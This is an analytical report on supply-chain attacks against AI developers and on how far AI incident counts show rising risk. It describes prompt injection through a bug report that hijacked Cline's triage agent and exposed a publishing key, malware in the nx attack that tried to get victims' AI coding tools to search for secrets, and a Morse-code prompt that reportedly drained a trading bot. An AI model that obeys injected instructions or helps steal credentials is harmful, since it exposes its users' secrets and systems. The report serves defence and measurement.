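Victims of planted code download and run it themselves, often on machines that no outsider could have connected to, so the attacker doesn't have to find a reachable server, as someone exploiting an accidental flaw would. An update removes an accidental flaw, but someone who has run a password stealer has to replace every password and key on that machine, because the attacker still has them after the program is uninstalled.

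### Why AI developers are exposed

Most modern software is built partly from packages, which are bundles of code for a particular job. Programmers download them from public registries such as PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart, npm. Many packages depend on others, which the installer fetches automatically, so a project can contain code that its owner has never heard of. AI developers also download models as files, some of which can run code when opened, and use agents that can install software by themselves.

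FutureSearch (2026), an AI company, published an engineer's record of receiving a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to AI models. The engineer had not chosen to install the library. The AI code editor Cursor started a connector that depended on it, and the installer fetched the malicious version six minutes after attackers had uploaded it.

Developers' computers are also valuable targets because they hold credentials for paid models, cloud servers and sometimes the registries themselves. According to SecurityBrief Asia, the security vendor GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets, such as passwords and API keys, exposed in configuration files for MCP connectors. Setup guides often recommend storing secrets in these files.

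### Hijacked packages

LiteLLM works with models from many companies, so it often handles the API keys for all of them. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the maintainers say they believe the attackers stole the login for publishing LiteLLM by compromising Trivy, a security scanner that the project used in its own checks. Datadog Security Labs, part of a security vendor, describes the attack as part of a campaign that had already affected Trivy, npm and the security company Checkmarx.

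The malicious versions searched computers for cloud logins, database passwords and other secrets and sent what they found to the attackers. The planted code was only in the packages that people installed, so a review of LiteLLM's public source code would not have found it.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* explains that one version began stealing secrets during installation, while the other did so only if the user ran LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests on to models. A bug in the first version made it start more and more copies of itself. The FutureSearch engineer found the malware with Claude Code's help while investigating why a laptop had frozen, and warned others.

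Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach linked to LiteLLM (Fortune, 2026). According to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), it was the first organisation to acknowledge publicly that the campaign had harmed it. The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. The Record reported the claimed amount as hundreds of gigabytes and said Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately respond to questions about the claim.

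The August 2025 attack on nx involved AI in a different way. Nx is a general software development tool, not AI software. Strumpflohner, writing for its developers in *S1ngularity*, explains that attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated checks, stole the token for publishing on npm, and released malicious versions. These versions searched victims' computers for secrets, tried to use the victims' own AI tools, such as Claude and Gemini, to help, and posted what they found publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Kurmi (2025), writing for a security vendor, calls it the first documented malware to use AI tools in this way.

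The AI tools gave the attackers limited help. The security vendor GitGuardian (2025) found that the malware had targeted the tools on 366 systems but obtained the file it requested on only 95 of them (26%). Some tools explicitly refused, and others may have failed for reasons such as an expired login. The malware also collected secrets with ordinary code, so the refusals didn't protect the victims. GitGuardian counted 2,349 stolen secrets from 1,079 systems, about half of them still valid when it checked. Two days after the first attack, the attackers used stolen GitHub logins to make 10,767 private code repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

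### A connector that turned hostile

The publisher of the npm package postmark-mcp built up trust, whereas the attackers behind LiteLLM and nx had to steal somebody's access. The package let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service, and its first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates to 17 September 2025, secretly copied every outgoing email to an outside server. The emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos.

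Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own connector on npm. Koi, the security vendor that discovered the change, reports that the publisher took Postmark's genuine code from GitHub and added one line. An assistant using the connector would have received only confirmation that its email had been sent. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but this did not protect people who had already installed it.

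The package contained nothing harmful when its early users installed it, so checking it then would not have protected them. They would have had to check every update as well.

### A fake OpenAI model

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached the top of the trending list on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security vendor HiddenLayer, reports that the page repeated OpenAI's description almost word for word but told users to run an extra program. On Windows, the program installed malware that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other files. HiddenLayer found nearly the same program in six other repositories under another account. Hugging Face removed the fake copy after HiddenLayer reported it.

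The harmful code was in a script next to the model, not in the model's weights. A file format that stores only numbers would not have helped, because the instructions told people to run the script themselves.

### Plug-ins for OpenClaw

OpenClaw agents can learn new tasks from plug-ins called skills, which contain written instructions and sometimes code. Users find skills on a public registry called ClawHub. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that ClawHub at first did not scan skills or require authors to sign them.

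Attackers took advantage of this within months. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign that Koi disclosed on 1 February 2026. By 5 February, security researchers had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills had names similar to popular ones and stole API keys, saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old.

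*Technical Report* (2026), a later study of threats from agent skills, confirmed only 76 malicious skills on ClawHub. The first count may still be right, because the study's researchers checked each of the 76 by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They counted copies separately if the author or name was different. Both figures are counts of uploads, not of people who lost something. The registry by Kumar and colleagues treats a campaign with many such uploads as a single record.

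### When an agent exposes the publishing key

A hijacked agent can also let an attacker release a malicious package. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes how this became possible at the company, which makes an AI coding agent. In December 2025, Cline set up a Claude-based agent to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run commands, so an attacker could use prompt injection in a report to take control of the agent, then exploit other weaknesses in Cline's automated systems to get the key for publishing on npm.

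The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its keys, but it deleted the wrong npm key and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which stayed up for about eight hours.

The only addition was a command that installed OpenClaw. Cline points out that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and considers the harm low. That seems fair for stolen data, but a powerful agent was installed on people's computers without their consent, and the attacker could have used the same key to release a password stealer. Prompt injection was only part of the cause. Cline had more than five weeks to act on the warning, and properly replacing the key would have prevented the release.

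### Downloads and victims

Reports of these attacks usually begin with a download count, because registries track downloads and there is no similar record of victims. The table compares these counts with the evidence of harm.

| Case | Downloads | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 46,996 in 46 minutes (FutureSearch); over 119,000 in about two and a half hours (PyPI) | Mercor confirmed a breach |
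| nx | About 6 million a week, all versions | Secrets stolen from 1,079 systems (GitGuardian, a vendor) |
| postmark-mcp | 1,500 a week (Koi, a vendor); just over 1,643 in total (ThaiCERT) | No named victim |
| Fake OpenAI model | About 244,000 (HiddenLayer, a vendor) | No count of victims |
| Cline | About 4,000 | Unwanted installation of OpenClaw |

Downloads can outnumber victims, because one machine may download the same package many times. Companies often test software on temporary machines that download every package afresh and are then deleted. Some downloads also do no harm. The LiteLLM version that affected only proxy users accounted for 14,532 (31%) of the 46,996 downloads FutureSearch counted.

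At 6 million installs a week, nx would be installed roughly 143,000 times in an average four hours, which is how long Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available. GitGuardian's 1,079 systems are less than 1% of that. Many of those installs would have been of older, safe versions, and GitGuardian may have missed some victims, so this isn't an infection rate. But the comparison suggests that the usual download figures are a very poor guide to the number of people harmed.

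Attackers can also fake download counts. HiddenLayer considers the fake model's downloads "almost certainly artificially inflated", and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that looked automatically generated. The attackers on ClawHub inflated theirs too.

Even a genuine download count can give a misleading number of victims. Koi assumed that a fifth of postmark-mcp's weekly downloads were in active use and estimated that the package had affected about 300 organisations, but admitted that this was guesswork. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a blog's headline about Cline, although the text says only that there were about 4,000 downloads. Occasionally a count is too low, because a company can download a package once and copy it to many computers.

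The two LiteLLM counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. LiteLLM and FutureSearch say PyPI blocked the bad versions after 40 to 46 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says it took 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI runs the registry and published its figure later, so the longer period is probably right.

### What the registries have changed

PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many for its staff to examine closely. It relies partly on outside researchers who scan packages and on a button for reporting malware, which 13 people used during the LiteLLM attack. Reports from trusted researchers can now trigger an automatic quarantine, as happened when the same campaign reached telnyx, a package for telephone services, three days after LiteLLM. The quarantine still came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

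PyPI also encourages projects to replace long-lived publishing keys with "Trusted Publishers". Under this system, the registry accepts releases from a project's approved build process, which receives a short-lived credential. A thief can't keep such a credential for weeks, as someone did with Cline's key. LiteLLM, nx and Cline have all made similar changes to how they publish.

FutureSearch argues that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the LiteLLM attack, which is plausible because the attackers bypassed the project's build process. But the nx attackers ran their own script inside the build process, so short-lived credentials alone might not have stopped them. The nx developers now also require a person to approve each release.

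Signing lets users check where a release came from. The malicious nx versions lacked the usual signature, which is how the developers knew they hadn't come through the normal process. But npm let people install unsigned versions, so the missing signature did little to protect users.

Users can also set a "cooldown", as PyPI recommends, so that the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. That delay would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM, telnyx, nx and Cline, which were all removed within hours. Waiting is risky when the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, as happened with Langflow, so PyPI advises making an exception for security fixes. If everyone waited, fewer users would come across malware by chance, as the FutureSearch engineer did, and detection would depend more on the people who scan new packages.

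A simpler measure is to fix, or "pin", the exact version of each package that a project uses. LiteLLM's official ready-made server package pinned its versions and was unaffected. Most projects don't pin versions, and FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM (88%) would have accepted a malicious version.

### What the scanners miss

ClawHub now scans its skills, but the results are hard to interpret. *Context Matters* (2026) found that OpenClaw's scanner had flagged 5,973 of 14,244 skills (42%), while VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, had flagged 36% of those it examined. OpenClaw's scanner flagged about five times as many skills as there were malicious ones in the February campaign, so many of the skills it flagged are probably risky or badly written rather than malicious.

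On another marketplace, Skills.sh, five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but 6,032 of those (72%) were flagged by only one. The comparison can't show whether these were more often false alarms or malicious skills that the other four scanners missed.

OpenClaw describes VirusTotal scanning as "not a silver bullet". *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) released the results of three kinds of scanner on 67,453 skills so that others could study where the scanners disagree. *After the Party* (2026) notes that the dataset's study relied on an automated verdict and left human checking for later. Measuring how much scanners miss would require people to examine a random sample of skills, including ones that no scanner had flagged.

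### Whether a few large hubs make attacks worse

Most AI developers get their components from a handful of places, including PyPI, npm, GitHub and Hugging Face, so a single theft can affect many of them. One stolen token let attackers publish under the name of nx, which has 6 million weekly installs. A hub's popularity rankings can also show a fake to people who would never have found it on an unknown website.

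A hub can block malware for all its users at once. PyPI stopped downloads of the LiteLLM malware with one quarantine, whereas hundreds of separate download sites would each have had to find and remove it. Hubs also give researchers one place to look for malware, which made Koi's audit of ClawHub possible.

But removal often comes too late for people who have already installed the malware. GitHub took down most of the secrets stolen through nx within about a day, but many still worked, and the attackers later used them. A central hub can therefore protect users most before they install a package. If npm had refused unsigned releases from projects that normally sign them, the nx attack would have failed in the form it took, without users having to do anything. Such a rule would sometimes block a legitimate emergency fix, but that seems acceptable for a package with millions of installs.

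Distributing software through central hubs probably helps defenders overall, but only if the operators check what they publish. ClawHub, for example, offered little protection when anyone with a week-old account could publish on it.

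## How fast incidents are rising

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, according to Stanford HAI. That is a 55% rise, and at the same pace the yearly total would double about every 19 months. The total stayed under 100 a year until 2022.

These figures cover every kind of AI incident, including robotaxi crashes and court filings with invented citations. They count only the cases that somebody reported and an editor accepted, which may be a small part of what happened. To judge how fast AI security risk is growing, we need to know how each database collects its cases and how much AI use grew over the same period.

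### Who does the counting

The human editors who run the AI Incident Database read news stories and public submissions and decide whether AI was involved enough for a case to qualify. Stanford HAI considers their records more reliable than automated ones, but the work is slow and favours English-language news and prominent cases.

The OECD's automated monitor collects stories about AI every day from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, according to the OECD. It therefore finds far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor logged 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the database had for all of 2025, and averaged 326 a month over six months.

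A third project, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's cases by cause, type and severity. Its charts can show which kinds of harm are common in that database, but they can't confirm that incidents are rising, because the project collects no incidents of its own.

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry from 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic papers and the other databases. They found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, which left 487 records. The registry excludes deepfakes, so most of the fraud cases described earlier would not qualify.

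| Collection | Who decides what counts | What one entry is | When entries arrive | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | An incident, with all reports about it | Days to years after the event | Cases outside English-language or prominent news |
| OECD monitor | Language models | An event in the news, including hazards | One to four days after the event | Anything the news doesn't cover |
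| MIT tracker | A language model labels existing cases | An AI Incident Database incident | After the AI Incident Database | The same cases as that database |
| Agent Incident Registry | Human curators | An event, a campaign or a flaw | Collected up to 5 September 2026 | Undisclosed events and many non-English sources |

Entries in the AI Incident Database can represent very different amounts of harm. A single entry covers the malicious OpenClaw skills on ClawHub, although researchers attributed more than a thousand uploads to that campaign. At least 15 new entries cover AI-generated media in Kosovo, most of them about a few fake videos or images each.

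The OECD's monitor sometimes logs a statistic as a single event. Its entry *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) covers the claim that organisations faced a record 1,968 cyberattacks a week in 2025. A fake photograph that started a rumour about two Korean actors also has one entry.

### Old events in new batches

The AI Incident Database publishes a summary of its new entries every three months. Atherton lists 101 entries for August to October 2025 (numbers 1153 to 1253). The next two batches had 108 and 109 entries, and the batch for May to July 2026 had 148, which looks like a jump of 36% in one quarter.

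According to the dates in Atherton's list, only 56 of the 148 incidents took place in that quarter, between May and July 2026. Another 35 took place between January and April, 53 took place before 2026, and four have no date. The oldest go back to 2020. Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, has a cluster of entries because Atherton noticed reports of fake media around its election and then worked backwards through the local news. Atherton had run similar searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news in the previous quarter, and warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

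Late entries also change the yearly totals. Of the 53 older cases, 41 date from 2025 and four from 2024. Stanford HAI probably took its totals before the editors added these. If so, including them would raise the totals to 237 incidents for 2024 and 403 for 2025, and growth would be 70% instead of 55%. TechRound reports that in an earlier count, the news site Cybernews examined 346 incidents for 2025, which would be 48% more than Stanford HAI's 2024 total of 233.

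None of these percentages is a fair comparison, because editors have had a year longer to find the 2024 cases. It would be better to count each year's incidents after the same delay, say twelve months after the year ended. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, suggests "nowcasting", a method that epidemiologists use to estimate how many people are ill now from reports that are still coming in. This would correct for a steady delay, but it would work less well when an editor spends a month looking for cases in one country.

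The count also depends on how much time the editors have. McGregor (2026) describes the database's need for money in *Funding the AIID*. If a donor paid for five more editors, the number of recorded incidents would probably rise sharply, even if incidents were no more frequent.

### How many are security incidents

Only a minority of the AI Incident Database's new cases involve security in the narrow sense. In the batch for February to April 2026, Atherton put seven cases under failures of agents and similar software and five under cybersecurity. The May to July batch has a single combined group with 11 cases. The share therefore fell from 11% (12 of 109) to 7% (11 of 148). Several notable agent cases from late July came after the cutoff, so the true figure for the quarter is somewhat higher.

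Some of these cases are serious. An X user reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot linked to Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. A Meta support bot reportedly let strangers take over well-known Instagram accounts. But at least two of the 11 don't fit the definition of an AI security incident used here. In one, a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court petition was reportedly meant to manipulate a legal AI system. In the other, a security vendor's AI-assisted report allegedly led to the blocking of a company's websites.

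Scams are more common, with 22 cases in the first batch and 27 in the second. Security incidents make up 28% of the two batches combined (72 of 257) if scams are included, and 9% without them. So at least seven in ten of the new cases concern something else, such as political fakes, sexual images or self-driving cars, and the 55% growth mainly reflects those cases. Stanford HAI's totals don't count security incidents separately, and two quarters are too few to show a trend in them.

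### What the OECD's monitor picks up

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* records events within days, so old events affect its count less, but among other problems, the count combines incidents with hazards. The total was about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 and about 19,565 in early December, an increase of roughly 33 a day. January 2026, the record month, averaged only 14 a day, but that figure covers incidents alone. The two rates therefore don't show that AI incidents more than doubled within the year.

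Hazards make up a large part of the list. Of 17 entries dated 1 or 2 December, nine were hazards, and seven of those were warnings or forecasts, including Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and a talk to students in Athens about deepfakes. Two of the 17 were breaches of real networks. In one, attackers used an AI-assisted program to get into an internet provider's servers and reached customer data. In the other, intruders used AI-assisted tools to break into Canadian government networks, affecting 4,600 people and organisations and compromising 125,000 documents.

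A sample of 17 is too small to estimate what share of the 19,565 entries are security incidents. But it shows that the total is a poor measure of harm, because the count rises whenever a regulator or a celebrity gives a warning.

The monitor can also count the same event more than once. It adds articles to an existing entry for four days, and the OECD says later articles are likely to become separate events. On 2 December 2026 it created an entry about Anthropic's use of pirated books to train Claude, although the company had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion over this. A story that stays in the news for months, as the Hugging Face break-in did, could appear many times.

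Comparisons with earlier years are uncertain too. In November 2024 the OECD began using language models to sort the news, and it is now relabelling older entries by the same method. Until it finishes, the change in method could account for part of any rise between 2024 and 2025. The OECD's description of the system gives the rate as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 a day in another.

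The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's contents into 14 themes, including cyberattacks. It finds that some themes' shares of the coverage are growing, some are shrinking, and some come and go. These changes help show where journalists' attention has moved. However, the shares always add up to 100%, so a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises.

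### Why the Agent Incident Registry gives no rate

The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to the subject of AI security, but Kumar and colleagues explicitly decline to infer from it how often agents cause harm. One reason is that the share of records with realised harm depends on how the events came to light. The table gives the full breakdown.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm |
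|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Flaw that a researcher or company disclosed | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

The share also depends on who was publishing, so it can rise without agents becoming more dangerous. It is 24% in the 336 records where a generative system itself took the action. One security researcher's website is the first source for 75 of those records. Without that site the share rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

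Autonomy may well be risky, but most of the apparent difference in harm between simple assistants and fully autonomous agents in the registry came from how people discovered the events. Among the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records came from researchers looking for flaws, who rarely hurt anyone, while over half of the records on fully autonomous agents came from real attacks and failures. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the whole registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources, and got 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need approval, 34% for partly autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones.

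Calculating an incident rate also requires dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use. Suppose the public learned of 10 harmful events in a year when people ran a million agent sessions, and of 30 two years later when they ran ten million. The number of known events would have tripled, but the number per session would have fallen by 70%. Nobody publishes the number of sessions across the industry, and companies have little reason to announce when a safeguard worked.

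Aviation has the same problem. NASA collects voluntary reports of near misses and errors from people who work in aviation, and Kumar and colleagues point out that, according to NASA, these reports can't show the total number of events or a stable trend. They still help investigators find out what goes wrong. The Agent Incident Registry is useful in a similar way, for example to someone designing a test for agents.

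### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys do not depend on journalists, because organisations can report incidents directly, including ones they never made public. Surveys also count organisations that had no incidents, so researchers can calculate the share that had one.

The consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders for Stanford HAI in 2024 and 2025, using the OECD's definition of an AI incident. In both years 8% said their organisation had experienced one. The share answering "no" fell from 89% to 87%, and the rest didn't know. The respondents came from several regions and industries, but none were from China.

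Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Stanford HAI presents this as an increase, but the share with ten or more, which contribute a great deal to the total, fell from 11% to 8%. Taking the middle of each range and counting "ten or more" as 12 gives a rough average of 4.3 incidents in 2024 and 4.4 in 2025. If "ten or more" is counted as 20, the average falls slightly, from 5.2 to 5.0. The survey therefore doesn't clearly show that affected organisations had more incidents overall. With only 8% of respondents in this group, a few unusual companies could also account for the change.

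Affected organisations became less confident in their response to incidents. The share that called it "excellent" fell from 28% to 18%, and the share that said it needed improvement rose from 13% to 21%. Their incidents may have become harder to handle, or they may have raised their standards.

Security vendors publish much higher figures. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps* (2026) summarises a survey by the vendor Bitdefender, in which 59.2% of respondents had experienced AI-driven social engineering (tricking people, for instance with a phishing email) in the past 12 months.

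The two surveys measure different things. A company can "experience" a phishing attack when one employee receives a fake email and deletes it, whereas McKinsey's respondents had a definition that required harm. Both figures would be correct if the organisations in both surveys were alike and about one in seven of those that experienced an AI-driven attack were harmed by it. McKinsey's respondents may also have thought mainly of failures in their own AI systems and left out attacks by outsiders, although the OECD's definition includes these attacks.

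Business leaders may never hear about a breach that their security staff dealt with, so 8% could be too low. Bitdefender's figure could be too high, because few people can tell whether a model wrote a phishing email, and a respondent who believes that most phishing now involves AI could answer "yes" without checking. Bitdefender also sells protection against such attacks. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many organisations suffered an AI security incident. McKinsey's survey is more useful for the trend because it was repeated, and it found no increase in the share of organisations affected.

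### Whether reports follow events

The rise in reports shows that AI security risk is growing quickly only if more reports reflect more actual incidents, incidents have grown faster than the use of AI, and incidents haven't become milder. People who believe the risk is growing quickly usually cite this rise as evidence.

The rise in reported incidents is well established. Stanford HAI finds a sharp increase in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which use very different methods. The two sources aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on the news. No plausible correction for late entries would remove the increase in the AI Incident Database.

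It is harder to show that the incidents themselves rose by as much, because journalists now write far more about AI. A fraud that a local paper would once have called a phone scam may now appear as an "AI scam". The OECD's team checked for this by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related news events. OECD (2026), the summary of a conference talk from January, reports that incidents were rising but their share remained stable. According to the monitor's website, however, incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

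A stable or falling share suggests that much of the rise in reports comes from growing news coverage of AI, but it doesn't prove that the number of actual incidents stayed level. If twice as many people use AI, there will probably be more AI news and more accidents, and the share could stay the same while the number of victims doubled. News coverage is at best a rough measure of AI use, since the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

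Some evidence suggests that real events did increase. Agents with access to databases and mailboxes were rare before 2025, so the damage they cause must have grown from a very low level. Police, banks and AI companies have also documented crimes in 2025 and 2026 that relied on tools unavailable a few years earlier. The number of AI security incidents has probably risen, but the true rate of increase could be well above or below 55%.

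### Incidents compared with use

If use of AI grew by more than 55% between 2024 and 2025, recorded incidents per unit of use fell. ChatGPT's user numbers are a rough measure of AI use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Dividing the AI Incident Database's totals by these figures gives 0.78 incidents per million weekly users for 2024 and 0.45 for 2025, a fall of 42%. With the late entries included, the fall is about 36%.

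This division has weaknesses. Many of the incidents involved models other than ChatGPT's, or no identifiable model. The user figures come from a single moment in each year, while the incident counts cover twelve months. Weekly users also vary in how much they use ChatGPT, from asking one question to running an agent all day. Still, ChatGPT's users grew by 167%, and none of the incident counts grew nearly as much. There is little evidence that incidents have grown faster than use for AI as a whole.

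It could nevertheless be true of particular uses. Agents may cause more harm per user than chatbots do, and a growing share of people use them. The calculation can't be repeated for agents because no public figures exist for their number of users or sessions. AI companies have these numbers for their own products.

The number of AI users is the wrong denominator for fraud, because a person who hears a cloned voice may never have used AI, and one gang with a good voice model can call thousands of people. It would make more sense to divide by the number of people fraudsters can reach. That number hardly changes from year to year, so incidents per person would have risen almost as fast as total incidents.

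Whether to measure risk per assistant or in total depends on who needs the figure. A company deciding whether to give its staff an AI assistant needs the risk per assistant. A police force or an insurer has to deal with the total, which can grow even while each use becomes safer, so AI security risk may be growing quickly for them but not for the company. Similarly, road deaths rose for decades in many countries as people drove more, although each mile became less dangerous.

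### Whether incidents are becoming more severe

A rise in incidents would be less worrying if most of the new ones were minor. The MIT tracker rates severity, but people disagree too much about the ratings to settle whether this is the case. In a pilot study, two reviewers independently read reports of 10 incidents and rated 10 kinds of harm for each. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, which counts only as "fair".

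Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least as closely as the reviewers had agreed with each other. MIT takes this as a sign that models can do the work, and they probably can sort cases by topic. On severity, though, the reviewers' agreement scored only 0.31, so matching it is a low standard. Part of the disagreement came from incomplete news reports, which a better model can't fix. The project plans a larger study and will relabel the whole database, so its severity charts may change.

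The Agent Incident Registry can't measure severity either, because it gives one record each to a deleted folder and a campaign with thousands of victims. Kumar and colleagues found too little information on financial losses to use it in their analysis.

The €95 million taken from Fideuram and the break-in at Hugging Face are worse than most earlier incidents of their kind. But if the database had grown by 55% with no change in typical severity, we would still expect some new records, because the largest case in a big collection is usually larger than the largest in a small one. Anthropic's risk scores for accounts banned for hacking did rise, perhaps partly because of better detection. Overall, the evidence that incidents have become worse is weak, and there is no good evidence that they have become milder.

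### The trend in each channel

The best-supported trend is the rise in flaws in AI software. The number of AI-related CVEs grew about twice as fast as the number for all software in 2025. But these flaws are hazards, and the evidence that they have caused harm is weaker. Attackers are exploiting more flaws in particular products such as Langflow, but there is no count of the victims.

Misuse of generative models is probably growing, judging by the AI companies' own reports and the number of scams in the databases. Its extent is unclear, and the FBI's AI label can't be used to compare years until the bureau reports on 2026.

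Harm by agents has certainly increased since 2024, when few people used them, but the trend can't be measured. A percentage increase from almost nothing means little. Attempts at prompt injection are rising, but confirmed victims are still so rare that one large case could change the apparent trend. The registry's 92 records of failures with no attacker depend on owners choosing to report them, often on social media, and an owner who restores the files from a backup may tell no one.

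### What reporting laws will reveal

Mandatory reporting could reduce this dependence on chance. In November 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* noted that AI incident reporting was not yet widely adopted, and examined nine safety-critical industries for lessons. Since then, the first reporting duties have taken effect for companies that make the most advanced models.

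California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The term covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from what the law defines as a catastrophic risk. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

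New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the European Union, the AI Act has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. The Act's accompanying voluntary code asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights.

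These laws should lead companies to report some events they would otherwise keep to themselves, particularly those inside their own laboratories. Regulators will see the reports first, and the public may see little. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Readers of the summary may not learn which companies or models were involved.

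Most publicly recorded cases would fall outside the laws. These rules do not require a report from a fraudster who uses a cloned voice, the bank involved, the owner of a hijacked Ray cluster or a company whose agent deletes its database. Even the break-in at Hugging Face is a doubtful case in California, because nobody was injured and the agents were taking part in a hacking test. A lawyer could argue that the agents had evaded their developer's controls, but the law's wording on deception is narrow.

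The first reports will also be a poor guide to the trend. A new reporting duty raises the number of reports from zero even if incidents aren't increasing, and companies may take a few years to agree on which incidents qualify. Kumar and colleagues mention a similar problem with a public database of ordinary data breaches, whose maintainers warn that disclosure laws affect which organisations appear in it. A state with strict disclosure rules can therefore appear to have more breaches than a state with none.

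California requires incident reports to include the date and a short description, but not how much people were using the model. Regulators could ask for the number of agent sessions along with the number of incidents. Companies can produce such figures, as Anthropic did for its cybersecurity tests.
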